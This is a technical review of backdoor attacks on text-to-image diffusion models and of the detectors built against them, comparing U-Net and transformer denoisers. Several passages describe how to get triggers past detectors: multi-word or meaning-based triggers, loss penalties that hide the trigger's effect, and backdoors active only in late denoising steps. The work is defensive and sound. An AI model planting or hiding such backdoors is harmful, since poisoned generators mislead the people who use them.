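The transformer tables don't include STEDF or T2IShield. STEDF was NDDL's closest rival on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it was slightly ahead on BadT2I (99.4% to 99.2%) and had an AUROC of at least 96.6% on three other attacks. It is therefore unclear whether NDDL is the best detector for transformers or only the best of the three its developers tested.

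Finding the trigger is useful because several repair methods require it. NDDL replaces each word of a suspicious prompt with several neutral words in turn, such as "the" or "with", and takes the median drop in the suspicion score. Using several substitutes guards against one that happens to interact with the backdoor. The developers first discard substitutes that change the scores of clean prompts too much. A word counts as part of the trigger if replacing it lowers the score enough.

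On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this method recovered the whole trigger in seven of eight triggered prompts. A miss matters if a repair follows, because erasing the wrong word damages an ordinary concept and leaves the backdoor in place. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the recovery rate was 96.0% when the trigger was special characters and 89.2% when it was a whole sentence, where the method has to find every token.

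### Attention maps are still available in an MM-DiT

T2IShield was designed for the separate cross-attention of a U-Net, so Zhai and colleagues concluded that it could not be used on Stable Diffusion 3.5. NDDL's detector, however, uses the joint attention weights of that same model. Detection based on attention is therefore possible in an MM-DiT, although nobody has shown how well attention works there on its own. The test of attention without the detector's other two summaries used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

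Which layer a detector takes attention from could make a big difference. On U-Nets, NDDL uses the earliest cross-attention layer. In the first block of an MM-DiT, the text tokens do not yet contain any information from the image, so the attention from image to text should still be close to ordinary cross-attention. If NDDL also uses the first block of Stable Diffusion 3.5, it avoids much of the later mixing of text and image that could make a detector like T2IShield less reliable.

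The defender also has to choose how to handle the softmax that text and image tokens share. Suppose an image position gives 0.2 of its attention to "dog", 0.1 to "bench" and 0.7 to other parts of the image. Rescaling the text weights to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33, which makes them comparable to U-Net maps. But rescaling also hides how much attention the text gets overall, which a trigger might change.

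### The first step or the middle of the process?

NaviT2I checks only the first denoising step for signs of a backdoor. NDDL, by contrast, detected backdoors best in the middle steps (16–30 of 50) and worst in the early steps (1–15), with the late steps (31–50) in between.

Zhai and colleagues support their choice with a theorem. For an ideally trained model and two different prompts, the difference between the noise predictions has an upper limit proportional to

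$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_t$ measures the noise relative to the image. This factor is 0.61 at $\sigma_t=1$ and 0.004 at $\sigma_t=0.3$. Once little noise is left, the latent shows what the picture will be, and the prompt adds almost nothing.

They also switched prompts during a 50-step generation, using a triggered prompt for some steps and a clean one for the rest. The final picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

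NDDL's result is compatible with this because the two methods measure different things. NaviT2I changes a word and records the network's immediate response, which is strong while the image is still unformed. NDDL follows a single generation. The latent starts as almost pure noise whatever the prompt, so triggered and clean generations differ little at first. The early shift carries over into later steps and has built up by the middle. Late in the process, according to the NDDL paper, clean generations vary so much that they can hide the difference. Its comparison used one attack, BadT2I, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the best stage could be different for other backdoors.

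On a rectified-flow transformer, there is a further reason to expect the first step to be informative. A noise predictor starts from a latent that is almost entirely noise, and its best guess is close to that latent whatever the prompt. A velocity predictor has to estimate $\epsilon-x_0$. At the noisy end it knows $\epsilon$ but not the image, so its best guess is

$$\epsilon-\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid c],$$

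the noise minus the average picture for the prompt $c$. If a trigger changes that average from dogs to birds, the whole change appears in the first output. NaviT2I reads activations inside the network and not the output, so this doesn't guarantee that it works, but it fits the 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

A detector that checks only one stage can miss a backdoor that acts at another. Braun and colleagues trained their invisible watermark into OmniGen2 only on the less noisy half of the process. The theorem does not rule out such a backdoor, since it describes an ideal clean model. NaviT2I checks the first step, where it would probably find nothing unusual. NDDL might do better, but only if the watermark's faint change to the latent exceeds NDDL's ordinary prediction error.

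### How much does a check cost?

NaviT2I's check runs the denoiser once for the full prompt and once for each content word. MS-COCO captions have about six content words, so the check takes about seven passes. Normal generation with 50 steps takes 50 passes, so the check adds about 14% more passes (7/50). Many models run the denoiser twice per step, with and without the prompt, to strengthen the prompt's influence. For these models, the check adds about 7% if it needs only the pass with the prompt.

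The fast version of FLUX.1 takes only four steps, so the same seven passes add 175% (7/4) to the computation for each image, and the user waits for 11 passes instead of four. Longer prompts increase the check's computation further.

| Content words | Passes for the check | Share of 50 steps | Share of 40 steps | Share of 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 14% | 17.5% | 175% |
| 20 | 21 | 42% | 52.5% | 525% |
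| 75 | 76 | 152% | 190% | 1,900% |

The last row is about the longest prompt that CLIP can take. FLUX.1's T5 encoder accepts up to 512 tokens, so its worst case is much longer, though few people write prompts like that. The masked prompts do not depend on each other, so a server with enough memory can process them together, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

Zhai and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per prompt for NaviT2I, 7.4 for T2IShield and 33.0 for UFID on an RTX 3090 graphics card. This comparison is somewhat unfair to T2IShield, which reads attention maps produced during generation. Its time therefore includes generating the picture, which a user with a clean prompt wants anyway. Including generation, a clean prompt takes 50 passes with T2IShield and 57 with NaviT2I. NaviT2I saves time when it blocks a prompt, because the model then never generates the picture.

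UFID generates four pictures however many steps the model takes, so its computation relative to normal generation stays the same on a fast model. With four steps, it needs 16 passes through the model, still more than the seven NaviT2I needs for a short prompt.

NDDL monitors a generation already in progress, so detection needs no extra passes. However, it must compute the summaries, one of which requires a matrix decomposition for every attention head at every step. These matrices are large in Stable Diffusion 3.5. NDDL's developers report no running times. Locating the trigger also takes a lot of computation. For a ten-word prompt with five substitutes per word, NDDL has to run 50 more generations, at least up to the end of the stage it monitors. NaviT2I, by contrast, has already scored every word by the time it raises an alarm.

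A four-step generator also gives NDDL very little data. It has only three transitions between steps, so a window of five does not fit. A defender would have to shorten the windows and retrain the network, and the middle stage, where detection worked best, would be one or two steps long.

### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attack is designed to evade a particular defence. NaviT2I looks for one word that stands out, so an obvious response is to spread the trigger over several words. Zhai and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with BadT2I's sentence trigger, "I like this photo." NaviT2I's AUROC was 89.7%, compared with 97.0% for the single invisible character. The attack success rate was 100%, but the backdoor also activated on 7% of clean prompts, which makes it easier to notice. A two-token trigger for VillanDiffusion did not help the attacker, as NaviT2I's AUROC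 was 99.9%.

Zhai and colleagues also tried a trigger with no fixed words, the style of the Bible. This backdoor barely worked, with an attack success rate of 28.5%, and 16.3% of clean prompts set it off. They suspect that the simple cross-attention of a U-Net cannot pick up such patterns well. If so, joint attention might make implicit triggers easier to plant in a transformer. But SemBD has since put a trigger based on meaning into the cross-attention matrices of a U-Net, so the U-Net cannot fully explain the failure.

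In a third test, the attacker added a training loss term that keeps the trigger's effect on the activations close to normal. Zhai and colleagues report that NaviT2I remained effective.

Implicit triggers that do work are a more serious problem for the detector. IBA activates on a sentence pattern, and masking almost any word breaks the pattern. In the earlier example, the four ratios might then be 12, 11, 12.5 and 11.5. All four are high, but none is an outlier. The score is the highest ratio divided by the average of the other three, which gives 1.1, less than for the clean prompt.

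*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* supports this reasoning, reporting an AUROC of only 54.9% for NaviT2I against IBA on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chen and colleagues, who developed SemBD, view NaviT2I more favourably on this point, describing it and similar detectors as effective against triggers based on words or syntax but much less effective against triggers based on meaning.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* proposes a detector, SET, for such cases. SET multiplies the attention scores by factors between 0.2 and 20 before the softmax and measures how much the attention layers' output changes. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are normally 0.73 and 0.27. A factor of 7 gives the first token almost all the weight, while a factor of 0.2 makes the weights nearly equal. SET learns the usual change in output from 1,000 clean prompts and flags prompts that produce a different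 one. Its AUROC against IBA was 92.9%.

SET seems very sensitive to its settings. With 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000, its AUROC fell from 95.1% to 44.5%, and changing only the choice of denoising steps lowered it to between 14.3% and 68.3%. More clean data should not make a sound detector worse than chance. This suggests that the published settings suit the particular test, and there is little reason to expect them to work on a transformer. SET also reads layers at one specific resolution in the U-Net's contracting and expanding paths, and diffusion transformers do not have these paths.

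NDDL does not depend on a single word standing out, so it might detect implicit triggers more easily than defences that do, but it was not tested against IBA or SemBD. An attacker who trains the model could add a penalty on NDDL's prediction error, much as IBA penalises unusual attention maps, and try to keep the shift below twice the error on clean prompts. NDDL's developers report no such experiment, and all the adaptive and implicit triggers described here were tested on U-Nets.

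## Can results on U-Nets and transformers be compared?

NaviT2I's AUROC against a style backdoor was above 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model, and 82.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer. This gap alone doesn't show that backdoors are harder to detect in transformers, because results for a single attack or detector can differ even more between two U-Nets, or between two papers that use almost the same U-Net.

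### Four attacks on three U-Nets

Li and colleagues compared TWIST, their attack that edits one layer of the text encoder, with three older attacks on three Stable Diffusion models. All three models have a U-Net. The trigger was "dog" and the target was a cat.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 91% | 0% | 79% |
| Personalisation | 100% | 96% | 50% |
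| EvilEdit | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| TWIST | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Every attack success rate (ASR) in the table is a whole percentage, which suggests that each test used 100 pictures, although the main experiments used 500. Even with only 100 pictures, sampling error cannot explain Rickrolling's drop from 91% to 0%, because the 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 100 ends below 4%.

That zero probably comes from a failed training run. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different text encoder from version 1.5 (ViT-H instead of ViT-L), but TWIST easily backdoored that encoder. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a transformer as its denoiser, a reader might take the zero as proof that transformers resist poisoned text encoders.

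The CLIP scores also suggest that the run failed. Li and colleagues add two scores, one for how well triggered pictures match the target and one for how well clean pictures match their own prompts. A working backdoor should raise the total, but Rickrolling lowered it from 31.71 to 28.29. If the clean score stayed near its usual 14.5, the triggered pictures scored about 13.8 for matching "cat", below the 17.2 for the unmodified model's pictures of dogs. Training had apparently changed how the encoder responds to "dog" without bringing that response closer to "cat". Li and colleagues don't describe tuning the rival attacks for this model.

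The SDXL results have a different problem. The unmodified SDXL had a much worse FID in this study (83.11) than in the tests by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (29.79). The personalisation attack lowered the FID to 64.86, and a backdoor should not improve clean pictures that much. Something in the setup, perhaps the picture size, seems to have been a poor fit for SDXL, and it may have affected the ASRs as well.

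TWIST's ASR on FLUX.1 was 95%, slightly below its results on the U-Nets. With 100 pictures, the 95% confidence interval would run from 89% to 98%. Li and colleagues also edited a different encoder in FLUX.1 than in the other models, so the small gap is not evidence that its transformer offers protection.

### EvilEdit between 13% and 100%

Several groups have run EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which share the same architecture and the same text encoder.

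| Who ran EvilEdit | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 75.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61.1% |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 46.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, image classifier as judge | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 37.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.75% |

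The lowest figure is an average over four pairs of objects. EvilEdit turned elephants into zebras in 25.4% of pictures and cakes into pizzas in 20.6%, but dogs into cats in only 2.2% and cars into cows in 2.8%. Li and colleagues attribute these results to unstable matrix computations in EvilEdit. Their own settings could equally be the cause, since other groups got far better results on nearly identical models.

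The scoring method probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues used an image classifier, as Lin and colleagues did in the stricter of their two tests. The 50 prompt templates used by Li and colleagues include "a sketch of" and "a collage of", and a classifier trained mostly on photographs may not recognise a sketched cat. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because the same classifier detected the target in about 90% of the images produced with the Rickrolling attack.

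The choice of rerun affects the paper's main claim. Li and colleagues claim a 78% improvement over the best attack of 2024, which is the difference between TWIST's 91% and EvilEdit's 12.75%. If EvilEdit had reached the 61.1% that Lin and colleagues measured, TWIST's lead would be about 30 percentage points.

Rickrolling is much easier to reproduce. Its ASR on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 was between 90% and 98% in tests by Li, Lin, Zhang, Chen, Jiang and their colleagues. A comparison of architectures should start with an attack like this one, because with EvilEdit, a 40-point difference between a U-Net and a transformer would be no larger than the differences between research groups.

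### T2IShield's two scores against EvilEdit

Detectors have the same problem. T2IShield looks for attention maps that are too similar. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (NaviT2I) reports that its AUROC against EvilEdit was at most 57.8%, while *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (NDDL) reports 85.8%. T2IShield is close to useless by the first figure but works fairly well by the second.

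| | NaviT2I paper | NDDL paper |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Prompts | MS-COCO captions | DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts |
| Triggered prompts | Only those that produced the target | 1,000 prompts with the trigger, no filter described |

The base model is the least likely explanation, because the two versions differ only in their training.

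The NaviT2I paper reports the lower figure even though it filtered out failed attacks, and this filter would be expected to raise the score. When an attack fails, the triggered prompt may look clean to a detector, so including failures usually lowers the score. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 85.8% on successful attacks, and half of the triggered prompts fail and look exactly like clean ones. The overall AUROC is then halfway between 85.8% and 50%, or 67.9%.

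That leaves the prompts as the most likely explanation. MS-COCO captions are plain sentences, while users of image generators often type long lists of details and styles. Attention maps could differ between these kinds of prompt even without a backdoor. All of NDDL's triggered prompts for EvilEdit also contain the words "beautiful cat", so a detector could gain some of its score by recognising prompts about cats. A tester can check this by running the same prompts through an unmodified model. If the AUROC stays high, the detector is responding to the wording.

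The version of T2IShield could matter too, since the accuracy of its trained classifier depends on which attacks were in the training data.

The lower figure fits better with other evidence on EvilEdit. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured 50.1% for T2IShield on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An experiment in the NaviT2I paper may explain why. It masked one word at a time and counted how many of the model's neurons exceeded a set activation level, using 500 samples for each denoising step. With Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt changed almost nothing, because the trigger controlled the whole picture. With EvilEdit and BadT2I, ordinary words kept their influence, so the words' attention maps should remain distinct.

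### The backdoor on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was in the text encoders

Both papers tested their detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist*. Because that attack leaves the transformer's weights unchanged, the tests do not show whether the detectors would find a backdoor in the transformer itself.

The table shows where the backdoor was in the detection tests on Stable Diffusion models.

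| | U-Net | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the text encoder | Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Backdoor in the denoiser | BadT2I and EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |

The models in the top row differ in their text encoders as well as in having a U-Net or a transformer. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one encoder, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three. Any encoder that stays clean could weaken the backdoor and its traces, whichever type of denoiser the model uses. NaviT2I's drop from above 99% to 82.8% could therefore come from the encoders, the transformer, the changed training objective or a less successful attack.

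The bottom row has only the test by Wang, Gu and colleagues. Their detector, Backdoor Sentinel, had an AUROC about 14 points lower on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for BadT2I's invisible-character trigger. The gap could exist because the detector measured a different signal on the transformer, or because the backdoor may have worked less often there.

Results for a poisoned encoder do not predict results for a poisoned denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I did better against Rickrolling, which poisons the encoder, than against EvilEdit (85.5%), which poisons the denoiser. This suggests that the tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 may be too optimistic about backdoors in the transformer. However, NaviT2I divides by the change in the text vectors, which should make encoder backdoors harder for it to detect. EvilEdit also changes only one object, which may explain NaviT2I's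 low score against it better than the backdoor's location does.

A detector that examines the denoiser can still detect an encoder backdoor, because attention maps depend on the text vectors as well as on the attention weights. Li and colleagues argue that TWIST evades T2IShield because it leaves the attention mechanism unaltered, but they did not test this, and T2IShield detected most of Rickrolling's triggered prompts even though Rickrolling also leaves that mechanism unaltered.

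### What BackdoorDM standardises

A benchmark can remove some of these differences. BackdoorDM, by Lin and colleagues, brings nine attacks, four defences and three visualisation tools into one framework. It sorts the attacks into three types and their targets into five, and defines measurements for each type. Separate measurements are needed because an output can be compared directly with a fixed target image, but checking for "any cat" requires a judge that recognises cats. BackdoorDM uses a multimodal language model as the common judge.

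The results show that the ASR depends heavily on the judge. If one group tested a U-Net with an image classifier and another tested a transformer with GPT-4o, the two models' ASRs could differ by a gap like the 24 points between EvilEdit's two ASRs, even if the models were equally vulnerable. A comparison also needs more than the ASR, which did not show that Rickrolling's whole-prompt version discards most of the prompt's other content.

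Lin and colleagues compare Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2.0, which both have a U-Net, and don't test a transformer denoiser. Their framework could be extended to one, but the comparison would still need matched models. Running the same code on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 would keep the judge the same, although the models would differ in encoders, training data and size.

### Designing a fair comparison

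The ideal test would use two generators that differ only in the denoiser. A developer would train a U-Net and a transformer of similar size from scratch on the same images and captions, with the same frozen text encoder and the same image autoencoder and training objective. Both models should reach similar quality on clean prompts before anyone attacks them.

Researchers could then run two separate experiments on the pair:

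- **Poisoned encoder.** They backdoor one copy of the text encoder and connect that same copy to both denoisers. The two generators receive identical text vectors, so any difference in the results comes from what the denoisers do with them.
- **Poisoned denoiser.** They leave the encoder clean and train the backdoor into each denoiser with the same trigger, target and poisoned data. BadT2I's loss is suitable because it compares the outputs of two models and does not depend on their internal layout.

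An equal training budget is harder to define. Li and colleagues list 53 seconds for Rickrolling, while Wu and colleagues needed 3.2 hours for a pass over 20,000 samples, so "the same attack" can involve very different amounts of training. Both denoisers should train on the same number of poisoned and clean examples, with the same number of learning rates tried for each. Even then, one may learn faster than the other. Measuring the ASR at several points during training would distinguish a model that resists the backdoor from one that learns it more slowly.

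Each experiment also needs several training runs with different random seeds. In this invented example, each run produces 500 test pictures.

| Denoiser | ASR in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 88%, 94%, 91%, 85%, 92% | 90% |
| Transformer | 70%, 93%, 86%, 78%, 88% | 83% |

Pictures from the same run share any peculiarity of that run, so they are not independent. Counting each run as one observation gives a difference of 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 18, so the transformer might even be easier to backdoor than the U-Net. Treating all 2,500 pictures per model as independent would narrow the interval to between 5 and 9. Most of the studies described here report one run per setting.

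One evaluator should judge all the pictures without knowing which model made them, and people should check a sample. The evaluator also needs two reference rates from the clean models. The floor is how often it sees the target in pictures from triggered prompts, and the ceiling is how often it sees the target when the prompt openly asks for it. The relative success of the attack is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

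Suppose the ASR is 76% on both models and both floors are zero. If the clean U-Net draws a recognisable target 80% of the time and the clean transformer 95%, the relative success is 76/80 = 95% on the U-Net and 76/95 = 80% on the transformer. Li and colleagues report a floor of 0% for all their models but do not report the ceiling.

For detectors, the tester should set a separate threshold for each model, using only clean prompts. NaviT2I and NDDL both do this, but their rule produces different false alarm rates when the models' clean scores have differently shaped distributions. Fixing that rate would be fairer. With 1,000 clean prompts, for instance, the tester can set the threshold at the score that only 50 of them exceed, then compare how many triggered prompts each detector catches on new data. T2IShield's trained classifier would not meet the clean-prompt requirement, because it learns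 from triggered prompts.

The tester should report detection separately for triggered prompts that produced the target and for those that did not. Otherwise a detector could look worse on a transformer just because the attack failed more often there.

### Which existing models come closest?

The denoisers that Esser and colleagues trained on the same data come closest to the ideal design, but none is a standard convolutional U-Net. A security researcher would probably have to train similar models.

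Among finished generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are the best match. Li and colleagues list the same two kinds of CLIP encoder for both, ViT-L and ViT-G, and Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5-XXL. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained partly on examples with T5-XXL switched off, so a tester can remove that encoder and still get usable pictures. The tester could then put the same poisoned CLIP encoders into both generators, provided the encoders' original weights match and both generators use the output of the same encoder layer.

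This test could show why poisoning both CLIP encoders replaced the whole prompt less often on Stable Diffusion 3 (70%) than on SDXL (90%) in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. If the rate for Stable Diffusion 3 rises to about 90% without T5-XXL, that clean encoder caused the gap. If it stays at 70%, the cause is more likely the denoiser or its training. Neither result would isolate the effect of the transformer architecture, because the two models also differ in training data, image autoencoder and objective.

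Other pairs of models are more useful as controls. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same architecture, so any difference between them shows how much results vary without an architectural change. In Li and colleagues' tests, TWIST's ASR was 100% on both, but the FID rose by 1.14 on version 1.4 and 0.64 on version 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 both use a U-Net but have different text encoders, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much a new encoder can change the results.

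None of the U-Net models that Li and colleagues list is a good match for FLUX.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses the CLIP-L encoder, but it takes the token vectors, while FLUX.1 takes only the pooled vector. A poisoned CLIP-L would therefore affect the two denoisers through different inputs.

For triggers outside the prompt, the experiments on BadRSSD are an easier starting point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues already tested four denoisers within one framework, and adding a convolutional U-Net of similar size would provide the missing comparison. This comparison would avoid the problem of text encoders, but it could not show how joint attention affects a trigger in the prompt.
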